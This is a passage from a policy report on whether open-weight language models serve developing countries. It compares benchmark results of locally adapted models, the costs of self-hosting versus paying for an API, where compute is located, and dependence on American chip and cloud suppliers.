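| AfriMMLU, three African languages | Sunflower 32B: 41.7% | Qwen 3 32B: 28.2% | GPT-4o: 64.8% | Akera and colleagues |
| SEA-HELM, seven South-East Asian languages | SEA-LION v4.8 120B: 63.4 | Nemotron 3 Super: 49.3 | – | AI Singapore |
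| CHOCLO, Latin American culture | Latam-GPT: 39.5% | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: 37.6% | – | Araujo |
| MMLU-ProX, academic questions in Spanish | Latam-GPT: 45.8% | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: 61.5% | – | Araujo |

The most likely reason for the difference between Uganda and Latin America is the base models' existing ability in each language. Llama was already good at Spanish, so adaptation could improve it less and could make it much worse, whereas Qwen could barely handle Acholi. Adaptation therefore seems to help most with languages that large developers have neglected, which supports the case for open weights in Africa and parts of Asia.

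There is less evidence of how these models are used than of how they score on tests. One adapted model in public use is Kenya's UlizaLlama, a version of Llama that provides health services for Swahili-speaking expectant mothers, as Dawn reported. Latam-GPT's applications in education, health and public services were still only planned in October 2026, when Microsoft agreed to contribute $250,000 in cloud credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

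A team that has collected its own text can reuse it when a better base model appears or its supplier stops publishing weights. Sunbird AI, a non-profit, has released a preview of *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and covers 67 African languages. It has also released a preview of *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, which is built on Google's Gemma 4 and covers 69. Sunbird therefore depends less on Alibaba than its first model would suggest.

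### India's model from scratch

*Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that Sarvam AI, an Indian company, trained both models from scratch, entirely in India, on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. It trained the larger one on 12 trillion tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also describes the models as pre-trained from scratch. According to Nvidia, the training used more than 4,096 of its H100 chips, at least 128 times as many as AI Singapore used. A simple adaptation would hardly need that much data or that many chips, so the claim that Sarvam trained the models from scratch is credible, even though most of the details come from Sarvam and its supplier, Nvidia.

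Sarvam did use other developers' models to help train and evaluate its own. It filtered some training tasks with open-source models, and for its Indian-language tests it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. In those tests, which cover 22 languages, Sarvam 105B won an average of 90% of its comparisons with other models. That is a good result, but Sarvam designed the test itself, with only 110 original prompts. On Artificial Analysis' general index, the model scored 18.

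Training from scratch also let Sarvam choose its own vocabulary. That vocabulary splits text in all 22 languages efficiently, which avoids the extra cost that Khmer and Tamil speakers face with Nemotron. The company uses Sarvam 105B for its assistant, Indus, and the smaller model for its conversational-agent platform.

This independence cost India's government 2.47 billion rupees, a little under $30 million, in funding and computing support for Sarvam, according to the country's Press Information Bureau. That sum also covers speech models, but it is about 50 times the reported cost of Latam-GPT. A poorer team can train from scratch only if it accepts a much smaller model. The South African start-up Lelapa AI did so with InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion weights and covers five African languages. It scored 24.0% on the AfriMMLU questions, which is no better than guessing.

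Sarvam built its newer model without adapting open weights, which disproves the claim that every developing country needs them. But its previous model, Sarvam M, was adapted from Mistral Small and scored only 8 on the same index. Working with open weights may still have given the team useful practice.

### Services that run on closed models

Some of the better evidence that AI helps people in poorer countries comes from services that use closed models. In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health gave its clinicians a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In Nigeria's Edo State, a World Bank trial in 2024 used Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, to tutor secondary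 pupils after school, and their English improved.

Neither service needed downloadable weights, although both could have lost access as Fable 5's users did. They also worked largely in English, which made it easier to choose a closed model. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a study of AI projects in the Global South for the think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg concluded that a system's fit with its local setting matters more than its benchmark scores. If they are right, a clinic's choice between GPT-4o and an adapted Llama may matter less than whether the tool fits into a consultation.

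Closed models can also use local knowledge without any change to their weights. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo suggests that Latin America might do better to collect data than to train models. A program can search a collection of local documents and add the relevant passages to the user's question. This method, called retrieval, works with both open and closed models. It would help a model that writes good Spanish but knows little about Peruvian cooking, though it would do much less for one that cannot understand Acholi.

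### Inherited assumptions

*An AI that speaks the language of Latin America* (Zea, 2025) reported that critics had warned Latam-GPT could reproduce the biases of foreign models. This concern applies to any adapted model, because its makers did not choose most of the text it was trained on. Adapted models also inherit the limits of their base models. On the same academic questions in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8% and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 82.9%. Gemma is less than half the size of Latam-GPT, but about two years newer than the model Latam-GPT was built on.

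Open weights can also carry political assumptions. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared models on a test of political neutrality. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 33.5% and 31.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.8%. But China's GLM-5.2 scored 91.0%, so the difference was not simply between Chinese and American developers.

The best reply to the objection comes from the same study, in which Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5 for the information company Thomson Reuters, partly to align it with values the company had chosen. The model's neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%, while its coding score fell by four points. Customers of a closed model could not have done this on their own. But whoever retrains a model also decides what counts as neutral, and a government could use the same method to make a model repeat the government's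 views.

The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole development programme cost about $40 million, which few ministries in poorer countries could afford. A group like Sunbird can make smaller corrections. For example, one pair of answers it used in training taught the model to prefer "Kabaka" to "Mwami" as the title of the king of Buganda. Such corrections fix only the mistakes that someone has noticed, so they depend on testers who know the country and its languages.

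## The cost of running models and the dependence that remains

Sunbird's main training run took about eight hours. A health service that relied on the finished model would need a machine running all year, and somebody would have to buy or rent it. Premise 3 therefore depends on running costs as well as on adaptation.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a language model at a useful speed, a computer keeps all the weights in fast memory. The memory they take up, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits per weight, but anyone who has the weights can round them to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

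| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Medium model | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | Two 80 GB accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | Eighteen 80 GB accelerators |

The figure for Kimi K3 is slightly too low, because Moonshot stores some of the weights at 16 bits. AMD (2026), whose chips compete with Nvidia's, put the released files at about 1.56 TB, which would take twenty 80 GB chips. AMD loaded the model on eight of its own 288 GB chips and ran it on 1,319 test questions, but made no claims about speed.

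K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. Most of the model consists of 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through just 16 of them. This saves much of the arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Loading a model is also much easier than serving thousands of people with it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* recommends 64 or more closely connected accelerators. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, priced 64 of Nvidia's B200 chips at 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.6 million, before power, cooling and upkeep. Other strong open models need less hardware. The same article estimated that GLM-5.2 would run on eight H200 chips, costing about $265,000.

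### Buying a machine or paying per token

Running a model yourself, or self-hosting, is cheaper than using an API only above a certain level of use, because a machine costs almost as much idle as busy, while an API bill grows with every question. Suppose each question to a health ministry is 1,000 tokens long and each answer is also 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning the model writes first.

Running a small model on a rented chip becomes cheaper than using an API at a fairly low volume of questions. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) priced an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on a rented Nvidia A100 at $2.50 an hour, or $1,800 a month, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, each of the ministry's questions would cost 1.8 cents through the API, so the two bills would be equal at 100,000 questions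 a month, or about 3,300 a day. At 300 questions a day, the API would cost about $160 a month, while the rented chip would still cost $1,800.

That comparison favours self-hosting, because Sonnet is an expensive alternative to an 8-billion-weight model. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated how long an RTX 5090, a high-end Nvidia gaming card, would take to pay for itself compared with a commercial API. At a million tokens a day, or 500 of the ministry's questions, it would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, which is far longer than anyone would keep the card. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take about 292 days.

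Most ministries would not ask the largest models enough questions to make buying chips cheaper than using an API. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it needs similar hardware. Its API costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reported. At those prices, each of the ministry's questions would cost 1.2 cents. Spreading the $3.6 million for 64 chips over four years gives $900,000 a year, enough to pay for 75 million questions through the API. Buying the chips would therefore save money only if the ministry answered more than 200,000 questions a day. At 10,000 a day, the API would cost about $44,000 a year. A smaller set-up like AMD's would lower the number of questions needed, if it ran fast enough.

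Traffic matters so much because the machine's cost is spread over the tokens it produces. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) estimated that self-hosting cost $3.16 per million tokens at five requests a second, less than any of the API prices in its comparison. At one request every two seconds, the same hardware would cost about ten times as much per token. The study used list prices for the APIs, and the discounts that many customers get would raise the amount of traffic needed to make self-hosting cheaper.

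Using hardware only during office hours also raises the cost per token. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) put the capacity of the older Kimi K2 at 507 million tokens a month on 16 A100 chips costing $240,000, based on eight hours' work a day, 22 days a month. Over four years, the hardware alone would cost nearly $10 per million tokens even if it were busy throughout those hours. If it were busy day and night, the cost would fall below $2.50. Few ministries have useful work for a model overnight, which is a good argument for sharing machines.

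A ministry paying per token can avoid depending on a single company by using an open-weight model, because several companies can host the same one. The ministry could switch between them without changing models, which is impossible when only one developer offers a model. It could also keep a copy of the weights on an ordinary disk in case every host stopped serving the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping both lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them. Without that capacity, the ministry could not use its copy until it found a machine to run it on.

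### Where the chips are

The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The paper also cites a 2024 count by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions, the places where companies rent out computers, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

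By that count, more than 160 countries had no public cloud GPUs, and the researchers called them the "Compute Desert". They put countries with chips suited to training in the "Compute North" and those with chips suited only to inference in the "Compute South". Open weights help the Compute South most, because a country there can run a model it could not have trained. In the Compute Desert, a ministry can still run a small model on a laptop or an office server, but for anything larger it has to import accelerators or send its data abroad.

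The count is two years old and leaves out private and university machines, so it understates the total. Some gaps are beginning to close. In the first half of 2026, CNAS added government-backed compute projects in Ghana and South Africa to its Index, the Index's first from sub-Saharan Africa.

### American suppliers inside national projects

When CNAS launched the Index in April 2026, about 70% of the projects had at least one disclosed foreign partner. By the August update, the share had fallen to 63%. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involved an American company, so about half of all the projects had a known American partner. The true share may be higher, because a project that discloses no foreign partner may still have one.

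CNAS found that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects. The true share is probably higher, because some projects have not disclosed their chips. Buyers can use AMD chips instead, as the K3 test showed, but AMD is also American. CNAS concluded that a national data centre built to avoid American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". It found it hard to imagine any near-term sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology.

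Abu Dhabi is spending $3.54 billion on its Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The data stays in the emirate, so the project meets the narrow definition of sovereign AI. But the American company Oracle operates the system, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies with headquarters in the United States to provide access to data. Chatham House identifies this power as a reason for other countries to seek domestic compute and open-source models. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers avoids this exposure, even if Nvidia made the chips.

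Shifting dependence from an American cloud company to a chip maker can be worthwhile. The cloud company can stop a service or hand over data at any time, whereas the chip maker has much less control over a machine it has already sold. The country still needs the chip maker to expand or replace the machine.

### What a free download leaves to pay for

Woodward and Rogoyski set out what a state without frontier AI companies could realistically buy. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates drawn from other people's work.

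| What the state would get | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| National control over data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
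| A model fine-tuned for national languages and priorities | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect by commercial developers |
| Independent testing and a supply of skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

The table does not show what open weights save. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that, on current trends, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A country can avoid that expense by downloading a free model that may be nearly as good. The remaining cost of fine-tuning is much smaller than the cost of machines and people, and some teams have paid less for it than the table suggests. Latam-GPT, for example, reportedly cost $550,000.

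Electricity costs less than the chips but can be harder to secure. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that 64 top accelerators draw about 45 kilowatts. Running them all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $59,000, not counting cooling. Where the grid fails often, the ministry would also have to pay for batteries or a generator, or accept losing service during blackouts.

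Staff are a recurring cost, and the only annual figure Woodward and Rogoyski give is for testing and skills. Someone has to install security updates, replace failed parts, check each new model before it reaches patients and be on call in case the service breaks. An API provider does much of this, though the ministry would still have to test the answers. Hardware also loses value quickly as faster chips appear, so the ministry would have to budget for replacements from the start.

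### Three replies, tested on a health ministry

Defenders of open weights have good replies to these objections. Those replies look different to a low-income country's health ministry, which needs to translate leaflets, sort disease reports and perhaps advise nurses.

One reply is that most work does not need a model as large as Kimi K3. Gomes points out that countries without GPUs can download smaller models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them locally. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's own below-frontier model, and that the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. The larger Sunflower model would need only about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, so a Ugandan ministry could run it on one good gaming graphics card to translate leaflets.

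Advising nurses is a harder test. Reda Sadki of The Geneva Learning Foundation, in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), tells ministries of health to measure the cost per successful task. Suppose a small local model costs the ministry 0.2 cents an answer and is wrong 30% of the time, while a large one costs 1.8 cents and is wrong 5% of the time. If each mistake takes 50 cents of a nurse's time to correct, an answer costs about 15 cents with the small model and about 4 cents with the large one. These invented numbers show why the price per token is a poor guide, though they leave out the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. The reply works well for leaflets and sorting, but for clinical advice the ministry would have to run a trial first.

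Governments can also share or subsidise compute. India's public programme provided the computers for Sarvam's models, and CNAS counted four new Indian infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. But India has enough universities, companies and ministries to keep large machines in use. A small country would probably have to share machines with its neighbours to use them enough for self-hosting to be cheap.

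Among the Index's projects, the African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town comes closest to a regional approach. It has a reported infrastructure grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, and plans to draw part of its power from solar panels. It aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 users at five or more institutions by its third. It is meant for universities and researchers, so a health ministry in Malawi could benefit from a model adapted there but could not count on the initiative to run a national advice line. Sending patient records to Cape Town would also make the ministry dependent on another country's institutions and laws, though perhaps on friendlier terms than a large cloud company would offer.

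The reply about installed hardware is the most persuasive of the three. If a supplier stopped selling chips, a machine the ministry already owned would keep working until it wore out, giving the ministry months or years to find another source. A ministry with $265,000 and a few capable engineers could get that protection with a strong model, and a ministry that needed only translations could get it for much less.

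Open weights do not protect a ministry from losing access to new chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but the legal authority behind it remains. Even without new controls, a small buyer may have to wait for chips, because chip production in 2026 is, according to CNAS, a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.

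Future chips may also be easier to control after sale. Gomes, who wants open weights to stay available, proposes making them safer through hardware that can verify what it is running. He discusses measures such as limits on unverified workloads and chips that work only in approved places. He wants a multilateral institution to help govern the system. If one government controlled it instead, that government could cut off a server already installed in Kampala almost as easily as it could cut off access to an API.
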